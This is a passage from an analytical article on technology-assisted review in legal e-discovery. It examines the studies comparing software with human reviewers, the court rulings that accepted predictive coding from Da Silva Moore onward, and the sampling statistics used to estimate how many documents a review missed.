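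A bigger problem with using the original review as the standard is that it may have been inaccurate. The two human teams disagreed on 1,487 documents, and Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon litigator who also co-wrote the study, decided which team was right on each. The re-review then counted 955 documents in the sample as responsive. The original lawyers had marked 488, and only 216 of those were among the 955. If the re-review was correct, the original $13.6 million review had found 23 percent of the responsive documents, and more than half of the documents it marked responsive were not. Software that reproduced the original decisions perfectly would have had the same 23 percent recall.

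The re-review could also have been wrong. Oot looked only at documents on which the two teams disagreed, so any mistake that both teams made went uncorrected. The teams may have read the Justice Department's request more broadly than the original lawyers did. The data don't show which review was right, and Roitblat and colleagues said they did not know which documents were truly relevant.

Grossman and Cormack showed how much depends on the choice of standard. They used F1, a single figure that combines recall and precision and stays low if either one is low:

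F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

F1 combines recall and precision into one score, so a review with 80 percent recall and 50 percent precision has an F1 of 62 percent. Team A's decisions scored 28 percent when measured against the original review and 68 percent when measured against the re-review that Oot had completed. That 40-point difference is far larger than the software's lead over the human teams, which was between 6 and 11 points. The re-review also couldn't be used to score both systems fairly, because one of the companies had used the re-review's results to set up the software. Grossman and Cormack called the comparison inconclusive, and that seems right. It does show that two competent groups of lawyers can review the same documents for the same request and produce very different sets.

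### The 2009 TREC comparison

Grossman and Cormack wanted to compare people and software on the same requests and documents, judged by the same standard, so they used data from TREC's 2009 Legal Track. The collection held 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and lawyers had written a mock complaint and seven document requests for it. Of the eleven teams that took part, Grossman and Cormack used the results of two, which together covered five of the requests.

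One was H5, a San Francisco company whose staff wrote many very narrow search queries, tested them on samples and refined them. The other was Cormack's own team at the University of Waterloo, which handled four requests. Its members first searched for examples and labelled them, at about 22 seconds a document. They then used active learning to rank the rest and worked down the list at about 3 seconds a document. The four requests took 118 hours in total.

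To represent manual review, Grossman and Cormack used the people TREC had recruited to grade the teams. These were mostly law students on two of the requests and lawyers from professional review companies on the other three. The reviewers read about 7,000 documents per request, and Grossman and Cormack estimated statistically how well they would have done on the whole collection.

An asterisk marks the better result wherever the difference was statistically significant (P < 0.001). No other difference came close to significance.

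| Request | Recall, TAR | Recall, manual | Precision, TAR | Precision, manual | F1, TAR | F1, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201, prepaid trades (students) | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2%* | 5.0% | 84.0%* | 9.5% |
| 202, transactions under an accounting rule (students) | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4%* | 26.7% | 76.4%* | 40.0% |
| 203, financial forecasts (professionals) | 86.5%* | 25.2% | 69.2%* | 12.5% | 76.9%* | 16.7% |
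| 204, destruction of documents (professionals; H5) | 76.2%* | 36.9% | 84.4%* | 25.5% | 80.1%* | 30.2% |
| 207, football (professionals) | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% | 82.8% | 83.7% |
| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7%* | 31.7% | 80.0%* | 36.0% |

The TAR teams had read, on average, 1.9 percent of the collection for each request.

Their clearest advantage was in precision. On recall, which matters more to a requesting party, they did significantly better on two requests out of five, while the manual reviewers were slightly ahead on two others. The average difference of 17 points was not statistically significant. Grossman and Cormack said so, and claimed only that TAR could match manual review on recall, with better precision and far less reading. (The teams were also aiming for the best F1, which was the goal TREC had set, and could have traded some precision for recall.)

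The average for manual review hides wide variation between topics. Professional reviewers found a quarter of the documents about financial forecasts and four-fifths of those about football, where they did as well as the software on every measure. Football is probably easier to recognise, since a forecast can be hard to tell from the many other numbers in an energy company's email.

The students' precision on request 201 was only 5 percent largely because so few documents were responsive. Waterloo's results imply that the collection held about 2,500 responsive documents. At 75.6 percent recall and 5 percent precision, the students would have marked about 38,000 documents responsive and been right about 1,900 of them. They would have wrongly accepted around 36,000 of some 834,000 nonresponsive documents. That is an error rate of only a little over 4 percent, but the mistakes would still far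 outnumber the responsive documents the students found. A law firm would normally check documents marked responsive again before producing them, if only for privilege, and would catch some of these mistakes. The precision gap therefore overstates the difference between TAR and a manual review with a good second check. That check would not recover the three-quarters of the forecasts that the professionals missed, because it would cover only documents already marked responsive.

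The extrapolation also adds uncertainty. Each document in a sample of 7,000 represented about 120 in the collection on average, and TREC deliberately made the share of responsive documents higher in the sample than in the collection. A few wrong decisions in the thinly sampled part could therefore add thousands to the estimated number of errors. Grossman and Cormack argued that this design, if anything, made the manual reviewers look more accurate. People miss more targets in visual search tasks when the targets are rare, and reviewers would have seen responsive documents less often in the whole collection. This argument is reasonable for recall, but nobody tested it on these reviewers.

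### The choice of teams and the disputed labels

Grossman and Cormack chose H5 and Waterloo because they knew these two teams had the best results. They said so in the article and corrected for it by multiplying each P value by 11, the number of teams. The main differences were still overwhelmingly significant. The correction accounts for the possibility that two of the eleven teams got lucky, but it doesn't show how the other nine would have compared with the manual reviewers, or how a law firm would do with a commercial product and staff who had never used it.

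Both teams also relied heavily on skilled people. At Waterloo, a professor who had designed the learning method ran the project, and a person read every document the team produced. H5 used queries that specialists had refined over seven or eight weeks. The result does not cover a party that trains a model for a few days and produces every document above a cutoff score without reading it. The article's title says that TAR *can* be more effective, which the evidence supports. Its conclusion that TAR "can (and does)" yield more accurate results holds for these two teams on four of the five requests, as measured by F1.

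The procedure for deciding which documents were responsive gave the teams some advantages over the manual reviewers. For each request, TREC appointed a "topic authority", a senior lawyer who played the part of the partner in charge of the case. The topic authority answered the teams' questions about what counted as responsive, wrote the guidelines for the manual reviewers, and made the final decision on disputed documents. A document was disputed only if a team appealed against the manual reviewer's label, and the reviewers themselves could not appeal.

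Appeals could change the scores considerably. In the 2008 exercise, which used the same procedure, teams appealed 966 of 13,339 labels, and the topic authorities sided with them about 80 percent of the time, according to Roitblat and colleagues. On one request, appeals raised the recall of the leading team, H5, by 47 percent, to 62.4 percent. The successful appeals may mean that the manual reviewers made many mistakes, that the topic authorities had come to share the teams' view of the request after hours of discussion, or both.

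Grossman and Cormack replied that the reviewers' guidelines were more detailed than anything the teams received. On request 202, for instance, the guidelines named the transactions and companies, which the Waterloo team had to work out for itself. They also noted that the teams had overlooked some of the reviewers' errors. Each of these errors counted as a correct label, which raised the manual score and lowered the team's. These points weaken the objection but don't remove it, because talking with the person who will decide the disputes may help more than detailed guidelines. Still, favorable rulings are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 25 and 87 percent recall.

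### Mistakes or differences of opinion

The reviewers' low recall would matter little if they had missed only borderline documents. To check, Grossman and Cormack looked at the requests about document destruction and football, both of which professional lawyers had reviewed. They found 211 documents that the reviewers had rejected but that the TAR team and the topic authority had both called responsive, and sorted them by the kind of mistake.

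| | Document destruction | Football | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive on any reasonable reading | 98 | 39 | 137 |
| Responsive under the topic authority's guidelines | 56 | 11 | 67 |
| Open to argument even under the guidelines | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The clear mistakes are hard to defend. In a search for documents about shredding, one reviewer rejected an email whose writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. In a search for documents about football, another rejected a demand for $80 in fantasy football dues. In the middle group, the topic authority counted automatic warnings that a mailbox was nearly full as documents about destruction, because they told people to delete things. The authority also counted a man's plan to leave early for his stepson's game as a document about football. A sensible lawyer might have ruled the other way on both. The reviewers had the guidelines and should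 have followed them, but in a real case the opposing sides might well argue over the guidelines.

Grossman and Cormack made these classifications themselves, and Cormack's team had competed on the football request. The topic authority had already ruled every document they chose responsive, so few were likely to look debatable. They also examined only documents that the reviewers had wrongly rejected, not the much larger number that the reviewers would have wrongly accepted. Even so, 137 obvious misses by professional reviewers in two small samples is a lot. Fatigue and inattention seem to explain many of them.

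In a later article, Grossman and Cormack argued more generally that inconsistent review was due mainly to human error. e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) contrasts their view with that of William Webber, Praveen Chandar and Ben Carterette, who found that the chance of two assessors disagreeing about a document depended strongly and consistently on where a search system had ranked it. Careless mistakes should be about equally common at every rank, so this pattern suggests that some documents really are more debatable than others. It does not rule out error, because a long document with one relevant sentence might get a low rank and also be easy to misread.

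Some lawyers would add that responsiveness is partly a matter of judgment about the case. Roitblat and colleagues quote the topic authorities from 2008, who wrote that the line between responsive and unresponsive documents depends on the risk of producing a document, who the opponent is, and how willing the client is to face a challenge. "Lawyers can and do draw these lines differently for different types of opponents," they wrote, concluding that nobody could fully automate document review. On this view, some of the differences that the studies count as inconsistency are judgments that lawyers are supposed to make.

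Roitblat and colleagues replied that software can copy such a deliberate choice. If the lawyers in charge want to read a request narrowly, they can label the training documents narrowly, and the software will apply that reading throughout. This may follow their judgment more closely than a large manual review would, since few if any of the 225 lawyers in the Verizon review knew much about the business issues or the strategy when they started. But it works only if the words of the documents reflect the choice. A lawyer who changes her mind about a request halfway through, because of something the other side has filed, also has to go back and change the labels.

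The dispute over causes matters for improving manual review, because a firm can catch careless mistakes by checking its reviewers' work but can settle a difference of opinion only by having someone decide. It matters less for choosing between manual review and TAR. Whether the reviewers were careless or interpreted the request differently, a party that paid them to read everything would still have handed over an incomplete set of documents. A requesting party therefore cannot insist on exhaustive reading on the ground that it finds everything. A producing party also cannot defend its own TAR review by citing H5's and Waterloo's results on the Enron emails. The manual reviewers' recall in the same exercise ranged from 25 to 80 percent depending on the request, and nobody could have known the recall for a given request without checking the results.

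## How courts accepted predictive coding, from Da Silva Moore onward

By the autumn of 2011 the main studies were in print, but apparently no American judge had published an opinion on predictive coding, and many lawyers would not use it until one did. In a trade magazine that October, Peck wrote that lawyers seemed to be waiting for a court to approve it, and that until one did they could take his article as a sign of judicial approval. The next month another judge referred *Da Silva Moore* to him for pretrial supervision. Peck told MSL's lawyers, "You must have thought you died and went to Heaven", when they raised predictive coding at the first conference.

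### The dispute and the protocol

The plaintiffs accepted predictive coding in principle but objected to how MSL wanted to use it. Their consultant conceded this in court in January 2012, and a month later their vendor called itself a proponent of the technology. Peck later corrected blogs that had misreported the case, explaining that he had not ordered anyone to use the software and had only ruled on disputes about how MSL would use it.

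MSL first proposed to train the software, rank the three million or so emails, and review and produce the top 40,000, at an estimated cost of $200,000. The review would have stopped after about 1.3 percent of the collection, before anyone knew how many responsive emails ranked lower. Peck rejected the plan, calling it a "pig in a poke." He said proportionality had to account for results as well as costs, so the cutoff would depend on the statistical results.

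After a hearing on February 8 he told the parties to write a joint protocol that followed his rulings, and he approved it nine days later. It set out these steps:

1. MSL's lawyers read a random sample of 2,399 emails from the whole collection, enough to estimate a percentage to within two points at 95 percent confidence.
2. They add examples from keyword searches, including 4,000 documents found with the plaintiffs' own keywords. Senior lawyers do the labelling.
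3. The software looks through the collection for similar emails. The lawyers check at least 500 of its new suggestions, correct the labels and run it again, for seven rounds in all.
4. They read another random sample of 2,399, this time from the emails the software has discarded.
5. They read every email the software still predicts to be relevant, and produce the ones that are responsive and not privileged.

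In Cormack and Grossman's terms this was a filtered review, so the software had the last word only on what to leave out.

MSL also promised to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document it labelled, including the irrelevant ones, which a requesting party does not normally see. The plaintiffs could dispute any label before Peck. After the sample of discards, the plaintiffs had five days to object, and MSL did not have to start the final reading until the parties or the court had settled the objection. Peck said he might order another round or two, "or five or 500", if the software was still "doing weird things" after seven rounds.

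MSL could still ask the court to limit its review if the software returned more than 40,000 documents, and it reserved the right to seek payment from the plaintiffs for the excess. MSL said it had spent, or expected to spend, about $350,000 on electronic discovery before the final review began.

Some of the most consequential exclusions came from the choice of whose email to search. The protocol covered the archived email of about thirty people. The plaintiffs wanted to add seven male colleagues, to compare their work with the women's, and the chief executive in France. Peck left all eight out of the first phase. He thought the plaintiffs could question the seven men under oath instead, and that the chief executive's emails with the New York executives would turn up in the New Yorkers' accounts. Even a search with perfect recall would have missed anything that existed only in the eight excluded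 accounts, and sampling the discarded documents could not have revealed what was missing.

The plaintiffs signed the protocol and, in the same document, objected to it "in its entirety". They had proposed their own protocol, which Peck had largely rejected. On February 22 they asked the district judge, Andrew Carter, to overturn the rulings. Peck published his opinion two days later and used part of it to answer them.

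### Peck's reasons

The plaintiffs argued that by approving the protocol, Peck was giving MSL's lawyers cover to certify an incomplete production as complete. Peck answered that no lawyer could honestly promise completeness and that Rule 26(g) does not require it. He was right, but the same answer can be used to defend a poor search as well as a good one. Lawyers must still certify that they made a reasonable inquiry, and the fact that no search can find everything does not settle how much a reasonable inquiry may miss.

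The plaintiffs also invoked *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the Supreme Court's 1993 decision on expert evidence. Under *Daubert*, a trial judge must keep unreliable expert testimony from the jury, and may ask whether anyone has tested the expert's method and how often it goes wrong. Peck replied that *Daubert* governs evidence at trial, and that nobody would offer MSL's emails to a jury as the result of a scientific process. Whether an email is admissible depends on the email itself (it may be hearsay or a business record), not on how MSL found it.

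That is correct for the emails MSL would produce, but the plaintiffs were worried about the ones it would not produce. Those emails would never reach a trial, so no later hearing would test the method that had excluded them. Still, judges had not applied *Daubert* to keyword lists or contract reviewers, and applying it only to software would have put the heaviest burden on the most tested method.

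Peck preferred to judge the process and its results. In his article he had written that he might care less about the science inside a vendor's "black box" than about whether the software found responsive documents with reasonably high recall and precision. A judge who takes this view does not have to understand how the software works, but depends entirely on someone having measured what it missed.

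Peck called it a myth that manual review is the "gold standard". He wrote that statistics "clearly show" computerized searches to be at least as accurate, citing Roitblat and colleagues and Grossman and Cormack. This overstates the evidence, because Roitblat and colleagues' Verizon comparison had no reliable answer key, and Grossman and Cormack's TREC comparison covered only two expert teams on five requests. Peck repeated Grossman and Cormack's warning that not all technology-assisted reviews are equal, but only in a footnote.

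Peck had a better argument, which depends much less on the studies. A method of uncertain accuracy can be a reasonable choice when the affordable alternative is probably worse. Nobody was going to read three million emails. Peck wrote that if a requesting party objects to predictive coding, the court should ask what method that party would use instead. The answer would usually be keyword search, and he could cite the 20 percent average recall that Blair and Maron had measured for it.

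His last general point was that the rules do not require perfection. Nobody seriously disputes this, but it does not distinguish a search that finds 20 percent of the responsive documents from one that finds 80 percent. To decide whether a search is acceptable, a court has to weigh what the search found against what it cost, which again requires a measurement.

Peck listed five factors that made predictive coding appropriate in this case:

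- the parties' agreement to use it
- the volume of material, over three million documents
- its superiority to manual review and keyword search
- the need for cost effectiveness and proportionality
- the transparency of MSL's process

The volume of documents and the cost of reviewing them gave MSL a reason to seek something cheaper than reading everything, but they were not evidence that predictive coding would work. The evidence that it was superior to other methods came from searches that other people had run on other documents. The parties had agreed to use the technology, but not to MSL's plan for using it. Of these factors, transparency helped the plaintiffs most, because it let them check the labels used to train the software and look at a sample of the documents it had rejected. It also depended most on MSL's goodwill. Peck recommended such openness to other lawyers but did not say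 that the rules required it, and later judges disagreed about how much a party must disclose.

### The missing pass mark

The plaintiffs' best objection was that the protocol did not specify how many relevant emails MSL could find among the discarded ones before the search was inadequate, though it required MSL to read a sample of 2,399. They argued that by not deciding this in advance, the court was "simply kicking the can down the road".

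Peck answered that he did not yet have the information to choose a number. He did not know how many relevant documents MSL would produce, or at what cost. The case might remain a dispute with five women or become a class action, which would justify a much more expensive search. The kind of documents found in the sample of discards also mattered. One "smoking gun" might require retraining the software or trying another method, while several emails that repeated what the plaintiffs already had might not matter. He wrote that such questions were better decided "down the road".

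These are good reasons not to adopt a rigid number, but Peck could still have set a provisional one, then relaxed it if the missed emails proved trivial or tightened it if they did not. The number mattered because each relevant email in the sample would represent roughly 1,200 among the discards, so tolerating ten instead of two would mean missing nearly 10,000 more relevant emails.

Waiting also favours the producing party. By the time the sample results are in, that party has paid for the training and will call any further work disproportionate. The protocol reduced this danger by putting the sample before the expensive final reading, but the party would already have spent much of the money.

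The protocol contained one numerical test for deciding when to stop training. MSL could stop before the seventh round if a new round changed the number of emails predicted to be relevant by less than 5 percent and the software predicted no new ones to be highly relevant. This test measures whether the software's predictions have stabilized, which can happen even when the software misses a whole category of relevant emails.

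Carter upheld Peck's rulings in April 2012. eDiscovery Law's *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* summarises his order. A district judge may overturn a magistrate judge's discovery ruling only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law, and Carter acknowledged that this standard is highly deferential. He found Peck's rulings well reasoned, noted that the protocol let the plaintiffs take part and included ways to measure reliability, and called their doubts about accuracy premature. He too put off deciding what would count as failure, but said the court would not stop the plaintiffs from getting relevant information if the method failed or the sample proved too small.

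Earlier that April the plaintiffs had asked for Peck to be removed from the case. ComplexDiscovery's list of key filings shows that Peck ordered MSL to stop producing electronic documents in May 2012, a federal appeals court denied the plaintiffs relief in April 2013, and the Supreme Court declined to hear their case that October. The list contains no report of how well the software had performed. Lawyers cite *Da Silva Moore* as the first case in which a court accepted predictive coding, though the court accepted a plan for using the software and checking it afterwards.

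### A tax case that tested the results

The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* had accepted predictive coding, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opposed it in a case before the US Tax Court. The IRS was arguing that transfers between two related companies were disguised gifts rather than loans, and it wanted the contents of two backup tapes. The companies said that reviewing everything on the tapes would take many months and cost at least $450,000, and asked to use predictive coding. The IRS called it an "unproven technology" and proposed that the companies hand over the tapes and reclaim any privileged documents later.

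In *Dynamo Holdings Limited Partnership v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2014), Judge Ronald Buch allowed predictive coding after hearing an expert witness from each side. The vendors who addressed Peck had not testified under oath. Buch thought it equally unreasonable to make the companies expose their privileged files or read everything, and he called predictive coding a "potential happy medium".

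His main reason was that a court does not normally tell a party how to respond to a discovery request. It would not decide whether a paralegal or a senior lawyer should read paper files, and he saw the choice between people and software the same way. If the IRS later had grounds to think the response was incomplete, it could return to court.

The analogy supports leaving the choice of review method to the producing party. It is weaker on the chance of discovering a mistake, because the IRS would have as much trouble learning what the software had left out as learning what a careless paralegal had. Buch's answer to the charge of "unproven technology" was weaker still, because it relied on his understanding that the technology industry, which sells predictive coding, widely accepted it. Like Peck, he compared it to an email spam filter. But an email user can check the spam folder at any time,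 while a requesting party can check the discarded documents only if the other side or a judge allows it.

The IRS returned to court, and the U.S. Tax Court's 2016 opinion in *Dynamo Holdings Limited Partnership v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* describes how the review went. The two sides had cooperated so closely that the IRS trained the software itself. It labelled 1,000 random documents for training and another 1,000 to test the result. The model did badly. The IRS then labelled ten more sets of about 100 documents, chosen to contain more relevant material, and two sets of 100 that the model had scored highly. The companies' technicians suggested a final test on 1,000 more documents but warned that the extra reading would probably not improve the model, and the IRS declined.

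The companies gave the IRS a table of forecasts for recall levels from 65 to 95 percent. The IRS chose 95 percent, which had a forecast precision of 3 percent. The software selected about 180,000 of roughly 407,000 documents, and the IRS reviewed them and kept 5,796.

The 180,000 documents were 44 percent of the collection, so a random draw of the same size would have captured about 44 percent of the relevant ones. If the software found 95 percent of them, it did little more than twice as well as chance. The 95 percent figure is also doubtful. If it is correct, the collection held about 6,100 relevant documents, or 1.5 percent of the total, and a random test set of 1,000 would have contained only about 15 of them. A forecast that relied mainly on such a set could easily have been far off. eDiscovery Science's *Understanding Dynamo Holdings Predictive Coding* (2016) describes the case as one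 of high cooperation, unusual methods and poor results, which is consistent with these calculations.

The IRS noticed the gap by using the results of earlier keyword searches. Before the training began, the companies had searched for 76 names, amounts and other terms, and had reported how many documents contained each. The IRS said that 23 of these terms appeared in 1,645 documents, and that 1,353 of those were missing from the production. The companies replied that the IRS had counted some documents more than once. They counted 1,360 documents, and said they had produced 440 of them and the software had excluded 765 as not relevant. They had sampled the 765 and found that many dated from outside the relevant period.

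Buch assumed for the sake of argument that the response was flawed, but still refused to order the companies to produce more. He wrote that the motion rested on two myths. The first was that human review is a perfect standard, which he rebutted by citing RAND's summary of the research. The second was that the rules entitle a party to a perfect response, when they require a reasonable inquiry. He acknowledged that a Tax Court rule treats an "evasive or incomplete" response as a failure to respond, but concluded that the companies' response was complete once they had produced what the algorithm identified as responsive.

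Read literally, that would make any software's output complete by definition. The ruling is easier to defend on these facts, because the IRS had labelled the training documents, chosen the recall level and declined the final test, so it could hardly blame the companies for the outcome. Even so, the refusal went further than Buch's reasons required. He could have ordered a review of all 765 documents without demanding perfection. A lawyer reading 50 an hour would finish in about fifteen hours, but Buch did not discuss what the review would cost.

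### From permission to "black letter law"

Between Buch's two decisions, Peck (2015) wrote in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.* that it was now "black letter law", meaning settled law, that courts will let a producing party use TAR if it wants to. Rio Tinto and Vale, two mining companies, had both agreed to use it, so Peck did not have to decide whether to allow it and could simply have signed their agreement. He wrote an opinion because e-discovery lawyers were interested in the issue.

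In support, Peck listed nine decisions besides his own. All came from trial-level courts, whose rulings do not bind other judges, and at least two were orders the parties had agreed to. Peck and Buch also drew on each other's writing and relied on the same few studies. Buch quoted Peck's magazine article at length in 2014, Peck called Buch's opinion "instructive" in 2015, and Buch's 2016 order quoted Peck again and described him as a leader in the field. The list supports Peck's point that judges had become willing to allow TAR, but it adds little to the studies as evidence that TAR works.

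The circle of experts was also small. In a later opinion in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.*, Peck explained why he had appointed Maura Grossman to handle TAR questions as special master, an outside expert who helps a judge manage part of a case. Vale had asked for her and Rio Tinto had objected. Peck called her one of the most knowledgeable lawyers on the subject, if not the most, and few people would have disagreed. She had also co-written the research he had relied on since 2012.

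In the most influential part of the 2015 opinion, Peck warned against holding TAR to a higher standard than keyword search or manual review. He reasoned that if opponents can challenge TAR on grounds that nobody raises against the older methods, a party may spend more on the resulting motions than it saves on review, and will go back to keywords. Requesting parties who insist on a higher standard for TAR could therefore end up with worse searches.

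The argument is sound but incomplete, because lawyers had rarely measured the recall of their keyword searches or manual reviews. Holding predictive coding to "no higher standard" could therefore mean measuring every kind of search or measuring none. Peck evidently wanted some measurement, since he suggested that requesting parties rely on an estimate of recall at the end of the review, samples of the discarded documents, and visible gaps in what they received.

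Software may also need closer checking than people because a badly trained model can miss every document of a certain kind. Careless reviewers mostly miss scattered documents, so other copies or replies may still turn up. The counterargument is that a model's mistakes are easier to find and correct once someone looks, because retraining applies the correction to the whole collection.

Later judges mostly assumed that parties could use TAR. The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023) covers decisions up to the end of 2022. In *Entrata v. Yardi Systems* (2018), a federal court in Utah held that a party did not need approval to use TAR if it had never agreed to use another method. A court in Oklahoma followed in 2022. A Nevada judge wrote in 2021 that she "need not be involved" in such an ordinary decision unless there was reason to think the method was failing.

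The proviso about other agreements mattered in *Progressive Casualty Insurance v. Delaney* (2014), where the parties had agreed that Progressive would run keyword searches and then read the results. Progressive later wanted to apply TAR to the results instead. The judge thought TAR far more accurate than either older method but refused to allow it, because Progressive had agreed to a different process and was not being open about the change.

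### The right to refuse

As early as 2012, plaintiffs in *Kleen Products v. Packaging Corporation of America*, an antitrust case in Chicago, asked the court to require the defendants to use TAR instead of keyword searches, which the plaintiffs called antiquated. The request tested whether finding more documents at lower cost was a reason for courts to require TAR as well as allow it. This time the producing parties called TAR new and untested. Judge Nan Nolan held hearings on how well it worked but declined to choose a method, and told the two sides to negotiate improvements to the existing searches. The plaintiffs eventually dropped the request.

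*Kleen Products* did not settle the question, because the defendants had already spent more than $1 million on keyword searching when it came up. In *Hyles v. New York City*, the City had not yet begun its review. Pauline Hyles was suing it for discrimination, and her lawyers proposed TAR as the cheaper and more efficient method. According to eDiscovery Law's *A Responding Party Cannot be Forced to Use Technology Assisted Review* (2016), the City declined because of the cost, and because past negotiations had gone so badly that it doubted the two sides could work together to train the software.

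Peck was also the judge in *Hyles v. City of New York*, where he gave "a decisive 'NO'" to the question of whether he could force the City to use TAR (Peck, 2016). According to the Sedona Conference, he agreed that TAR is in general cheaper, more efficient and superior to keyword searching, and that keywords might well produce a less complete result in this case. But the City only had to conduct a reasonable and proportionate search, not use the best tool. Peck wrote that a time might come when refusing TAR would be unreasonable, but "We are not there yet." ComplexDiscovery quotes this passage and also reports that he would have liked the City to use TAR.

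Peck relied on Principle 6 of the Sedona Conference's guidance, which holds that the party responding to a request is best placed to choose how to search its own records. This principle explains why courts let a producing party use TAR, or refuse to use it, over its opponent's objection. TAR's accuracy helped make its use acceptable, but did not decide whether a party could refuse it.

There are reasons to let the producing party choose the search method. It pays for the search and certifies it, and a party forced to train software it distrusts might train it badly. But the principle depends on the producing party knowing its own files and wanting to find what is in them. Peck had written in 2012 that lawyers often do not know what their clients hold. A party with something to hide also has a reason to prefer the weaker method, and a rule of deference does nothing to discourage that choice.

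Other courts followed *Hyles*. In a 2020 case about Mercedes-Benz emissions, the special master let the company search by keyword, although he considered TAR more efficient. The company had argued that translated documents, redactions and unusual acronyms would make TAR ineffective. He observed that no court had yet forced TAR on a party that objected.

The Sedona Conference nevertheless counts three decisions that ordered parties to use TAR, all after discovery had gone wrong. In *Independent Living Center v. City of Los Angeles* (2014), the parties had argued for months over search terms and completed little or no discovery by the deadline, so the court ordered TAR for more than two million documents. In *OSI Restaurant Partners v. United Ohana* (2017), a Delaware court made the plaintiff run TAR, at its own expense, over documents it had produced without having a lawyer read each one.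 In *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), after many complaints about how slowly the City was reading its documents one by one, the court told it to start using TAR. The City had been allowed to refuse TAR in *Hyles*, but it had not yet begun its review in that case, and in *Winfield* its chosen method had already delayed discovery.

### Courts outside the United States

Courts in Ireland, England and Australia accepted TAR within about two years of one another, mostly because of cost. The High Court of Ireland was first, in *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v. Quinn* (2015), where the bank wanted to use TAR and its opponents objected. The judge found that, for large collections, TAR was at least as accurate as manual review and probably more accurate, and that it would save time and money even if it were only equally accurate. He required checks that would let others verify each stage.

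In England, *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property* (2016) concerned 17.6 million documents from backup tapes, or 3.1 million after duplicates were removed. Both sides agreed to TAR and asked the High Court to approve it. The court gave ten reasons for doing so. One was that reading so many documents would be unreasonably expensive when a cheaper method existed, even for a claim worth tens of millions of pounds. The court also found no evidence that the software was less accurate than people, which is a much weaker statement than the Irish one. It expected software applying one senior lawyer's judgment throughout to be more consistent than many junior reviewers each applying their own. It also noted that the parties would have time to try something else if the software failed. None of the American opinions emphasized that safeguard as much, although it answers part of the worry about leaving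 the test until the end.

A few months later, in *Brown v. BCA Trading* (2016), the English court allowed TAR over an objection. The party that held most of the documents estimated that keyword search would cost roughly twice as much, and the court saw nothing to suggest that TAR would find less.

The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, reached the same result in *McConnell Dowell Constructors v. Santam* (2016), an insurance dispute over a gas pipeline. The case involved about 1.4 million documents, not counting duplicates. At a minute each, one lawyer working forty hours a week would have needed about 583 weeks, or more than eleven years, to read them. The judge considered such a review incompatible with the court's statutory duty to resolve cases efficiently and at reasonable cost.

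## How sampling estimates what a review missed

Several of these judges allowed TAR before anyone knew how well it would work in their case, and counted on a later check of the results. That check has to include documents the review left out. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels on the documents a search selected, however many there are, cannot put any useful limit on what it missed. Even if every unread document were responsive, everything the reviewers had seen would look the same, so no calculation based only on what they have seen can rule this out. Someone has to check the discarded documents, and since there are usually too many to read, lawyers read a random sample.

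### Where the number 2,399 comes from

In *Da Silva Moore*, MSL agreed to read two random samples of 2,399 emails. The same number became an "odd fixation" in the field, as Yang, Lewis and Frieder put it in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021). It comes from the standard formula for the sample needed to estimate a percentage:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / E²

E is the margin of error, here 0.02. The value of z for 95 percent confidence is 1.96. (If many people each drew a sample this way and calculated an interval from it, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true percentage.) The true percentage is p, which nobody knows yet, so statisticians put in 50 percent, the value that requires the largest sample. This gives

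1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02² = 2,401

A sample from a limited collection can be slightly smaller, because no document comes up twice. For three million emails, the corrected figure is

2,401 / (1 + 2,400 / 3,000,000) = 2,399

The size of the collection hardly affects the size of the sample needed. A collection of 100,000 documents would need a sample of 2,345, and one of 30 million would need 2,401.

Lawyers describe such a sample as "95 percent, plus or minus 2 percent". The 95 percent is the confidence level, and the 2 points are the margin of error on a share of the sampled documents, such as prevalence or elusion. Neither figure describes recall, though the phrase is easy to misread as a promise of 95 percent recall. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, would rather lawyers said "a random sample of size 2,400". They think the usual wording intimidates practitioners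 and makes the estimates sound more precise than they are.

The 2-point margin is also wrong for most samples of discarded documents, because it applies when about half the documents are responsive. When only 1 percent are responsive, the margin for the same sample is about 0.4 points, which is still 40 percent of the rate the lawyers want to estimate.

### An elusion test

The null set is the documents a review leaves out of the production, and elusion is the share of those documents that are responsive. For example, in a collection of 1 million documents, reviewers read 100,000, produce 80,000 as responsive and reject 20,000, which leaves 900,000 unread. A lawyer then reads a random sample of 2,399 unread documents and finds 24 responsive ones.

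- Elusion: 24 / 2,399 = 1.0 percent
- Missed documents: 1.0 percent × 900,000 = about 9,000
- Recall: 80,000 / (80,000 + 9,000) = about 90 percent

Another sample of the same size might easily have contained 18 responsive documents, or 31. Statisticians therefore calculate a range of elusion rates compatible with finding 24. At the upper limit, a sample would have a 2.5 percent chance of containing 24 or fewer responsive documents, and at the lower limit it would have the same chance of containing 24 or more. Here the limits are about 0.64 and 1.48 percent, or 5,800 and 13,400 missed documents, so recall is between about 86 and 93 percent. A lawyer who took "plus or minus 2 percent" literally would have allowed for elusion as high as 3 percent, which would mean 27,000 missed documents and recall of only 75 percent.

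This calculation treats the 80,000 as exact, which is reasonable if people have read all those documents and judged them correctly. It also leaves out the 20,000 documents that reviewers read and rejected, although these belong to the null set too. If a tenth of them were responsive, recall would fall to about 88 percent, and a sample drawn only from the unread documents would not include any of those mistakes.

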